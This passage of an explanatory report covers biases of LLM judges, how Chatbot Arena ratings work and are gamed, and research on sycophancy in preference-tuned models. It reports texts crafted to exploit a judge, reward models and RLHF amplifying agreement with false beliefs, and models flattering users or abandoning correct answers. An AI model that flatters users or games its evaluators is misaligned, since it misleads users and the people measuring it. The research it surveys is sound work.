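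The judge was not easy to fool in general, and texts that simply praised themselves or asked for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. But correcting for length bias increased the reward for exploiting another weakness. The winning AlpacaEval text had a raw win rate of 76.9 per cent, and the correction added almost ten points because the text was short.

This experiment involved no training, and anyone who read a single answer would see that something was wrong. It matters for community models because of the unverified part of the leaderboard, where the top entry scored 78.5 per cent, 21 points above the best verified one. After this experiment, a high score alone could not rule out cheating, though the gap doesn't show that anyone cheated.

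### Judges' taste for formatting and for their own answers

Ordinary answers can also exploit a judge if they have features it overrates. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which produces headings, bold type and bulleted lists. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A second set of pairs tested length the same way, with one answer padded to nearly three times the other's length.

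| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik calls formatting the dominant bias, which fits every judge here except Llama. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. As a check, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the judge models chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. The human sample is very small, but the gap is wide. A developer who labels preference pairs with one of those four models will probably train a model to use more bullet points than people want.

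Better instructions help judge models, but only to a limited extent. Soumik's most effective procedure asks the judge to score several criteria and reason step by step, then asks again with the answers in reverse order. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, to 69.5 per cent. The best result for any judge was 71 per cent.

Judge models also favour their own answers. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that judge models choose their own responses 70 per cent more often than humans choose them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the text.

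A judge model's apparent preference for its own answers may come from a mistake it shares with them. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) point out that a judge that got a question wrong is likely to vote for a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. If the answer is its own, the vote looks like favouritism. They estimate that allowing for this could reduce the measurement error by 89.6 per cent. Comparing a judge with outside judges, as the medical study did, doesn't remove the problem, because a judge with a mistaken belief will overrate any answer that repeats it.

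The distinction matters less for community models because many of them were trained on GPT-4's answers and then judged by GPT-4, so they could benefit from both its habits and its errors.

There is also good evidence in favour of judge models. *Correct Looks Better*, a 2026 conference paper by Remeli and Hardt, used questions with known answers to compare a ranking based on judges' preferences with one based on accuracy. On four of five benchmarks, the two rankings disagreed on the order of only 6 to 9 per cent of model pairs, and correcting for style and self-preference changed little. But in 60 per cent of comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, and in those cases the judges relied on superficial cues. Such cues may matter much more for requests for advice, stories or conversation, which often have no single right answer.

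### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, replaces the judge with the public. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Averaging each model's wins would be unfair, since some models meet stronger opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that turns preference pairs into rewards in RLHF. Each model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$, which the site converts to a score $s_i$ on the scale used for chess ratings:

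$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

The ratings are the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent, and a lead of 11 points means a little under 52.

Small differences at the top of a leaderboard are fragile. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing three in every 100,000 votes (0.003 per cent) could change which model came first. They removed the most influential votes rather than random ones, but a developer needs only a slight advantage to gain several places.

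The formula can use shared opponents to rank two models that were never paired, as long as the conditions of the contest stay the same. Those conditions have changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. Meanwhile, the site had retired about 88 per cent of open models and 80 per cent of closed ones. Voters no longer saw these models, so their ratings depended on earlier kinds of prompt. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a change of tasks altered the final ranking.

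### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the organizers' reply

"The Leaderboard Illusion", by Singh and colleagues, audits two million Chatbot Arena battles, in which users vote between two models' answers. The audit covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Its best-known finding is that developers could privately test variants under false names, see how they scored, and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before it released Llama 4, while the audit found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers had a stake in the matter because they work at Cohere, which had entered its own open models and thought the site showed them too rarely.

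The team entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to see what a developer could gain. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two versions of a larger model, which had done about equally well in internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between.

Large companies also received more of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. To test how much training on this data helps, they used SFT to train three versions of a seven-billion-parameter base model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the examples. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

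| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Singh and colleagues see the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. Some prompts on the site did recur, with 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 repeated word for word in January. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether the answers became more useful in conversation. Since the experiment used SFT, it also provides little evidence about preference tuning.

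The organizers, who then called themselves LMArena, answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| Open models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard | The share is 40.9% if open-weight models such as Llama count |
| Private testing can add 100 points or more | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades as new votes arrive |
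| Identical models got different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise |
| The testing policy was unstated | LMArena had published it in March 2024 |
| Large companies got special treatment | Anyone may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine in 2025 |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used ArenaHard and a judge model, not people's votes |

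LMArena added that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also promised to mark retired models clearly and to label some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

Some of this dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues' own figures for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6 per cent of the data, close to LMArena's 40.9 per cent. LMArena has the better case on the simulation. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, although more variants should bring a larger gain.

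The reply about identical models is correct that the gap in their scores was noise, but it misses the purpose of the test, which was to show that a developer who may publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. New votes remove that advantage, but not the advantage of a variant that scored higher because voters liked its manner, since new voters will like it too. LMArena regards such gains as real improvements, but whether they are depends on how well votes track usefulness.

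In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that the organizers' first responses on Twitter had not addressed cherry-picking. Willison wanted a footnote for each top model showing how many variants its developer had tried and how they scored. Arena's narrower remedy, in place since September 2025 according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, is to label anonymously tested models "preliminary" after release until enough new votes arrive.

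LMArena was right that the training experiment involved no human votes. The company has since published better evidence, from an experiment that did use them. In October 2026, Arena reported training an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on five million of its visitors' votes combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live image leaderboard. It isn't clear how much of the rise came from the votes, and the result may not apply to text models.

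### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that an experimental version had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That version was not the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the ranked model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder also noted that the score differences between models were often marginal.

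Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. When he left as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said in an interview described in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

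Few real-world cases come closer to a controlled comparison. The two versions came from the same company, and voters on the same site judged them within weeks of each other, but they finished 30 places apart. Outsiders can read the published battles to see what won votes. But they can't run the ranked version on other tests, and they don't know how Meta tuned it, so they can't tell whether the tuning made it less accurate, or by how much.

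### Style control, and a reward model trained on votes

Arena tries to discount manner statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add the differences in style between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_{\text{length}}=\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}$$

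Here $\beta$ is a model's strength after the correction, $\ell$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters care about feature $k$. The other features are the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Dividing by the total makes the length difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20. AlpacaEval's correction estimates the effect of length separately for each model, whereas this correction assumes the effect is the same for all models.

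When Li and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length affected votes far more than formatting did. So voters on the site seem to differ from most of Soumik's judges, whose verdicts depended more on markdown than on length.

Like AlpacaEval's correction, this one can remove credit for useful content, such as a worked explanation that makes an answer longer and more accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to run randomized trials of the effects of length and markdown.

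Style control is still in use. A thread by andreferretti, in *Text style control is out of sync*, concerns a model missing from the style-controlled rankings in 2026. But the published changes in rank are two years old, and they can't show how far the correction moves today's models. Arena has extended the approach several times:

- LMArena noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive and introduced sentiment control.
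- In August 2025 it stopped applying style control to search by default, because style affected votes differently there.
- In May 2026 it corrected for two biases in a new kind of battle that begins partway through a conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.
- In July 2026 it added a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

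Each correction requires someone to spot the bias first, as Park's length penalty for DPO does.

Arena now also rates models before anyone has voted on them. Arena's *AutoEval scores* describes the reward model used for this, which was trained on millions of votes. Its rankings of models released after its training data ended had a correlation above 0.98 with rankings from real votes. Arena suggests using the scores to shortlist models from a large pool. This is best-of-$n$ selection against a learned reward, which eventually lowered true quality in Gao's experiments. The correlation is high for models as developers make them now, but it could weaken if developers begin choosing variants by this score.

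### What community entries add

Most of the evidence about public votes comes from companies, which had the means to test dozens of variants. Their behaviour shows how far developers will go when a high rank is worth money. Community entries are more useful for tracing causes. Snorkel named its starting model, prompts and ranking model, so anyone can follow the preference for long answers from PairRM to the tuned model and on to AlpacaEval. For Maverick, the only public information is two ranks and a sentence about human preference. Snorkel's case also shows that a developer can produce a model that exploits a judge without a large budget or any intention to do so, although Snorkel is itself a company.

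Hobbyists had one large-scale contest with real users. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, invited anyone to submit a model and put the entries straight into the app. Chai calls this the first language-model competition that users evaluated. The prize fund grew to a million dollars, and by then more than 1.4 million people used the app each day and their feedback determined the rankings.

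Chai's leaderboard uses feedback from people chatting with fictional characters on an app, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers side by side and vote. Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, has proposed ranking models by how much developers use them through OpenRouter, a service that makes it easy to switch between models. Those developers run their own tests and pay for the models they choose. People chatting with a fictional character have no such test. They may keep talking because the character is well written or because it flatters them, and either would raise the model's score. Readers can't tell which from a model's rank. They would need to compare conversations from models that did well with conversations from models that did badly.

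## Why preference data can reward flattery

Users reward flattery when they keep chatting with a character because it flatters them, and raters reward it when they mark the more agreeable of two answers as better. In the standard account of sycophancy, raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them, a reward model learns this preference, and optimization amplifies it, much as it amplifies a preference for long answers. Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, which a program can measure by counting tokens, because agreement is often appropriate and someone has to decide whether the user was right.

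### How often raters prefer agreement

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then fitted a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

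$$p(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers. These two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong, so Sharma and colleagues tested that case separately, using 266 common misconceptions.

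In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above an unexplained correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured agreement, because the team had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

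Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the chosen answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake, but reinforcement learning against it made Claude 2 more likely to do so. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SFT versions of three open models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as their preference-tuned successors.

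Many requests have no correct answer to check against, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. A model can protect it by validating the user's feelings, hedging instead of giving clear advice, accepting a doubtful premise, or siding with the user in any conflict. On open requests for advice, 11 models validated the user in 72 per cent of answers on average, compared with 22 per cent of human answers. When the team presented a conflict from each party's viewpoint in turn, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong 48 per cent of the time.

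Cheng and colleagues also conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. Their earlier preprint, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing, or to suggest coping with a situation the user could have changed. The data show a clearer preference for a soothing manner than for bad advice. Only 99 of the requests came from UltraFeedback, which is too few to show what that dataset rewards.

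### When the user deserves agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separate deserved from undeserved agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and separately judge whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this method to hh-rlhf, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

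| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think this weakens the claim that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. The last row is less reassuring, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that pushed back in those cases. The two groups saw different examples and had different instructions, so the table can't show which of these caused the difference.

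A model trained on many preference pairs in which the user was right, and agreeing was the better response, may learn that agreement itself is rewarded and then agree with users who are wrong.

Much of the community's preference data comes from judge models, which follow written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether those instructions could introduce sycophancy. They wrote grading criteria that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning against a judge that applied them. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than in models trained with criteria that played down the same values. A carelessly worded judging prompt can therefore add some sycophancy without any human rater, but the effect was small even though the team had searched for values likely to produce it. Values chosen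 at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### When optimization increases agreement

A small preference for agreement can still have a large effect on a model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses a false belief in request $x$, and 0 if it does not. Because the RLHF optimum weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, the rate of agreement changes by

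$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive if the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than its other answers. Optimization then increases agreement, and if the covariance is negative, optimization reduces it. (The paper's own $\beta$ is the inverse of the usual one, so its formulas look slightly different.)

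With a high beta, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$, and the condition reduces to a comparison of two averages. If $p$ is the starting share of agreeing answers and $\Delta$ is their average reward minus that of the corrections, then

$$\text{change in agreement}\approx\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

Agreement increases if agreeing answers earn more on average.

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers agree with the user, and agreement earns 0.2 extra reward. A judge with this preference would choose agreement over an equally good correction only 55 per cent of the time. At a beta of 0.5, the extra reward multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.4}=1.49$, and the optimal model agrees in 50 per cent of its answers. At a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{2}=7.39$ and the share is 83 per cent. The approximation gives 50 and 88 per cent, so it is too high at the lower beta.

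Preferences in real data are strong enough for this to matter. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where one answer was more agreeable, voters chose that answer 59 per cent of the time. Some surely chose it because the agreement was deserved or the answer was better in some other way, so 59 per cent overstates their preference for flattery. But in the example, a preference of only 55 per cent doubled the rate of agreement at the beta Labonne used for NeuralHermes.

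The result also depends on the starting model. If only 1 per cent of its answers agree with the false belief, the same reward at a beta of 0.1 raises the share to 7 per cent rather than 83 per cent.

When optimization is strong, average rewards can be a misleading guide to which answers become more common. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user gets a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten get 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, gets 5. Corrections average 0.5, so agreement has the higher mean. If 40 per cent of answers agree before training, that share rises to 41 per cent at a beta of 10. At a beta of 1, where optimization is stronger, it falls to 10 per cent because the excellent corrections become much more common. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could instead increase the share that agree.

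Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the labels. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, $\Delta$ equals the average log-odds that they choose agreement over correction. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose they choose agreement 60 per cent of the time for nine in ten agreeing answers, but only 1 per cent of the time for the tenth, which is very bad. They then choose agreement in 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

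### Testing the theory on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often open reward models favour agreement, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored them all with the reward models. The supportive answers had a higher average reward on 30 to 40 per cent of questions.

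That figure could be too high or too low. The two sets of instructions probably produced different tones, and a reward model may have scored answers higher for their encouraging tone rather than for their agreement. Some questions also have no wrong answer, such as one printed in the paper that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

More usefully, the gap predicted how optimization would change sycophancy. The team sampled answers from LLaMA3-SFT-v2, an open model that had not yet had preference tuning, and used a reward model to pick the best of $N$. Sycophancy rose with $N$ on questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version that the model's developers had trained further with PPO was more sycophantic than the original.

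The paper also derives the smallest change to the reward that would stop optimization from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average over its answers that correct the user. In the example with 0.2 extra reward, $\lambda$ is 0.2 for both values of $\beta$, and agreement stays at 40 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction gives the model closest to the ordinary RLHF solution among all models that agree no more often than the starting model.

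They did not train a model with the correction. A developer who tried would need a program that detects agreement with a false belief, and the model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The correction also does nothing about the 40 per cent of answers that agreed at the start.

### Experiments by an individual and two students

Individuals can now run such experiments. *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* describes how the blogger JNK234 deliberately made Qwen3-8B flatter users and then tried to undo it. The training data came from 817 factual questions, each with four kinds of pressure, such as an appeal to a professor's authority. The model wrote its own flattering answers, and JNK234 trained it on 3,236 of them using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A larger Qwen model then judged more than 20,000 test answers.

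The model's overall sycophancy rate rose from 0.256 to 0.467 after training. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and suggested another answer, the model abandoned 60 per cent of its correct answers, up from 26 per cent before training. It also flattered bad arguments more often, with the rate rising from 3 to 39 per cent, although the training data contained no such arguments.

JNK234 then applied DPO to 3,074 pairs in which the honest answer was preferred, and the overall rate fell to 0.268. Preference tuning therefore removed most of the sycophancy that SFT had introduced, which shows that it can help when the pairs favour honesty. The recovery was less complete than the overall rate suggests, because the model still agreed with wrong suggestions more often than the original had (0.447 compared with 0.393).

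The reduction in sycophancy from DPO was also fragile. When JNK234 resumed training on the flattering answers, sycophancy returned within five steps, whereas the original Qwen had not quite reached the same level after 50. The blog post takes this, along with a test of the model's internal activity, as evidence that DPO suppressed the behaviour without removing it. That is plausible, but the DPO model had already been through 147 steps of flattery training, so its faster return to sycophancy is not surprising.

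In the sequel, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, training on the same pairs with SimPO lowered the rate to 0.176, well below the original model's. The model now gave up only 10 per cent of its correct answers when challenged. JNK234 suspects that DPO did less because its loss ties the model to a reference, which in this case was the sycophantic model. But SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways, and JNK234 needed several runs to find a learning rate that worked. JNK234 acknowledges that testing two methods on one model can't settle the question.

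In a Stanford course project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) trained a very small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, on preference data that favour flattery. They used Google's Gemma 3 to write new preferred answers to UltraFeedback's prompts in a sycophantic style, and kept the original rejected answers. After SFT, followed by DPO on these pairs, the model tended to praise the user instead of answering. GPT-4o-mini rated it lowest of all the versions for helpfulness, relevance, factuality and harmlessness. It won 26 per cent of 50 comparisons with the untuned base model, while a model trained on ordinary UltraFeedback won 82 per cent.

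But the students changed the training settings as well as the style. They trained the sycophantic version with a beta of 0.0075 for at most 100 steps, and the ordinary one with a beta of 0.1 for two passes over the data. A beta that low could have damaged the model regardless of what the pairs contained. The project also measured the quality of answers, not how often the model agreed with false claims. It shows that a small model can learn exaggerated praise from preference pairs very quickly, but not how much sycophancy ordinary UltraFeedback produces.

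### Community models and the GPT-4o update

Independent developers have built sycophancy tests for finished chatbots. Spiral-Bench has a language model play a suggestible user over a long conversation and records whether the chatbot encourages delusions or pushes back. Syco-Bench checks, among other things, whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute. Both tests score a model as released, so to learn whether a hobbyist's tuning made it more sycophantic, someone would have to run the same test on the model it was tuned from.

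People who use models for role-play describe a related fault they call "positivity bias", in which villains turn kind and stories drift towards happy endings. Preference data that favour a soothing manner could cause this, but so could a company's safety training, if the hobbyist started from its instruct model. The complaint alone isn't enough to tell which is the cause.

The best-documented case comes from a company, OpenAI, which updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI later said publicly that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy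 in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy.

This fits the theory well. Adding a reward that favours agreement raises $\Delta$, and the trial users who liked the new model presumably shared the preference that had shaped it. Thumbs-up ratings may be especially risky because the person who wrote the request also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent raters, since a user with a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that match it. Nobody has tested this conjecture. If it is right, it also applies to Chatbot Arena's votes, but less to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated answers to other people's prompts.

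OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect across 14 models when they placed a profile of the user directly before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, more than twice the effect of their judging criteria. When a user complains that a model flatters them, the cause may therefore be partly what the chat program adds to the prompt.

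OpenAI could inspect its own reward signals, but it has not released the update's weights or the ratings, so outsiders can't check its explanation as they could for many community models.

### Training models to consider other people

Preference pairs can teach a model to push back as well as to flatter, as the Qwen experiments did with factual questions. Personal advice is harder because there is no answer key. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the interests of the other people involved as the standard.

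Their method, PlurPO, starts with a request about a conflict. The model lists people the user's actions would affect and keeps the three most relevant. It writes ten varied answers, some from those people's viewpoints. A frozen copy of the model then simulates whether the user and each of those people would accept or veto each answer. Each training pair consists of a preferred answer that everyone accepts and a rejected answer that someone vetoes. The team trains the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO that also raises the probability of the preferred answer.

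For example, a researcher who is too busy to review papers asks whether an AI can write the reviews. An answer about the need for self-care might satisfy the researcher, but the papers' simulated authors would veto it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of request and report these results:

| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the model's and people's rates of endorsing the user, on general advice | 17.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
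| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clears a user whom Reddit readers judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both parties when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

These reductions are large, and the supervision came from the model's own judgments, but they don't show that the model gives good advice. The endorsement rates in the first two rows leave out answers that take no clear position, and on general advice the trained Qwen3-8B took a clear position in only 28 per cent of answers. The team also trained a separate model for each kind of request, so the results don't show how one model would handle them all. On the Reddit posts, PlurPO more often blamed users whom readers had cleared.

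Training a model to stay neutral was not a good substitute. The team tried DPO using neutral answers as the preferred responses, and the resulting model almost never endorsed or criticized an intention to cause harm. But it still validated the user's emotions and accepted their account. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid and did not address the cheating.

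As a side effect, PlurPO led some models to answer as one of the people in the story, explaining how the user had hurt their feelings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needed an extra round of preference tuning to stop this. Building the pairs also takes a lot of computing, because every request needs many answers and simulated verdicts. But the pairs made with Qwen3-8B also reduced sycophancy in Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size. The team is releasing the pairs, so a hobbyist could train on them without repeating the simulation.

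## At which stage of training models learn to agree with users

A released model has been through several stages of training and could have learned to agree with users in any of them, though the standard explanation for sycophancy is preference tuning. Outsiders can find out which stage is responsible by testing the checkpoints of fully open models. Two papers from 2026 did this, partly with the same models, and their conclusions look opposed. One found that preference tuning more than doubled how often a model dropped a right answer, while the other found that most sycophancy was already present before preference tuning.

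Pretraining on ordinary text comes before SFT and preference tuning, and produces the base model. Some developers add mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data at the end of pretraining. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model for answers that a program verifies as correct.

### A sharp rise in OLMo 3

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested each of OLMo-3-7B's checkpoints from SFT onwards. After the model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objected without naming another answer, in one of 11 ways ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The team counted how often the model gave up its right answer on 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly.

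OLMo 3 gave up 12.5 per cent of its right answers after SFT, 31.6 per cent after DPO and 33.0 per cent after RLVR.

The DPO data had two main parts of 125,000 pairs each. For one, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models. The other used delta learning, which needs no judge. Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer, and Qwen3-0.6B, about fifty times smaller, wrote every rejected one. Geng and colleagues hypothesized in 2025 that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta that gives the method its name. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs also contrasts a strong model's answers with a weak model's.

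When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on each part separately, the rate rose to 21.1 per cent with the judged pairs and 38.1 per cent with the delta-learning pairs.

### Learning the difference between two teachers

The student dropped 38.1 per cent of its right answers, far more than either of the models that taught it. Under the same objections, Qwen3-32B dropped 13.6 per cent and Qwen3-0.6B dropped 0.6 per cent. A student that merely imitated the stronger teacher should have ended up near 13.6 per cent. Blank and colleagues argue that the actual student learned the difference between the teachers instead.

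DPO's mathematics makes this plausible. Suppose model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers, one from each, the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that each teacher gives to answer $y$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Putting that reward into the best solution for RLHF gives

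$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An answer therefore becomes more common whenever $C$ is likelier than $R$ to give it, even if $C$ itself gives it rarely.

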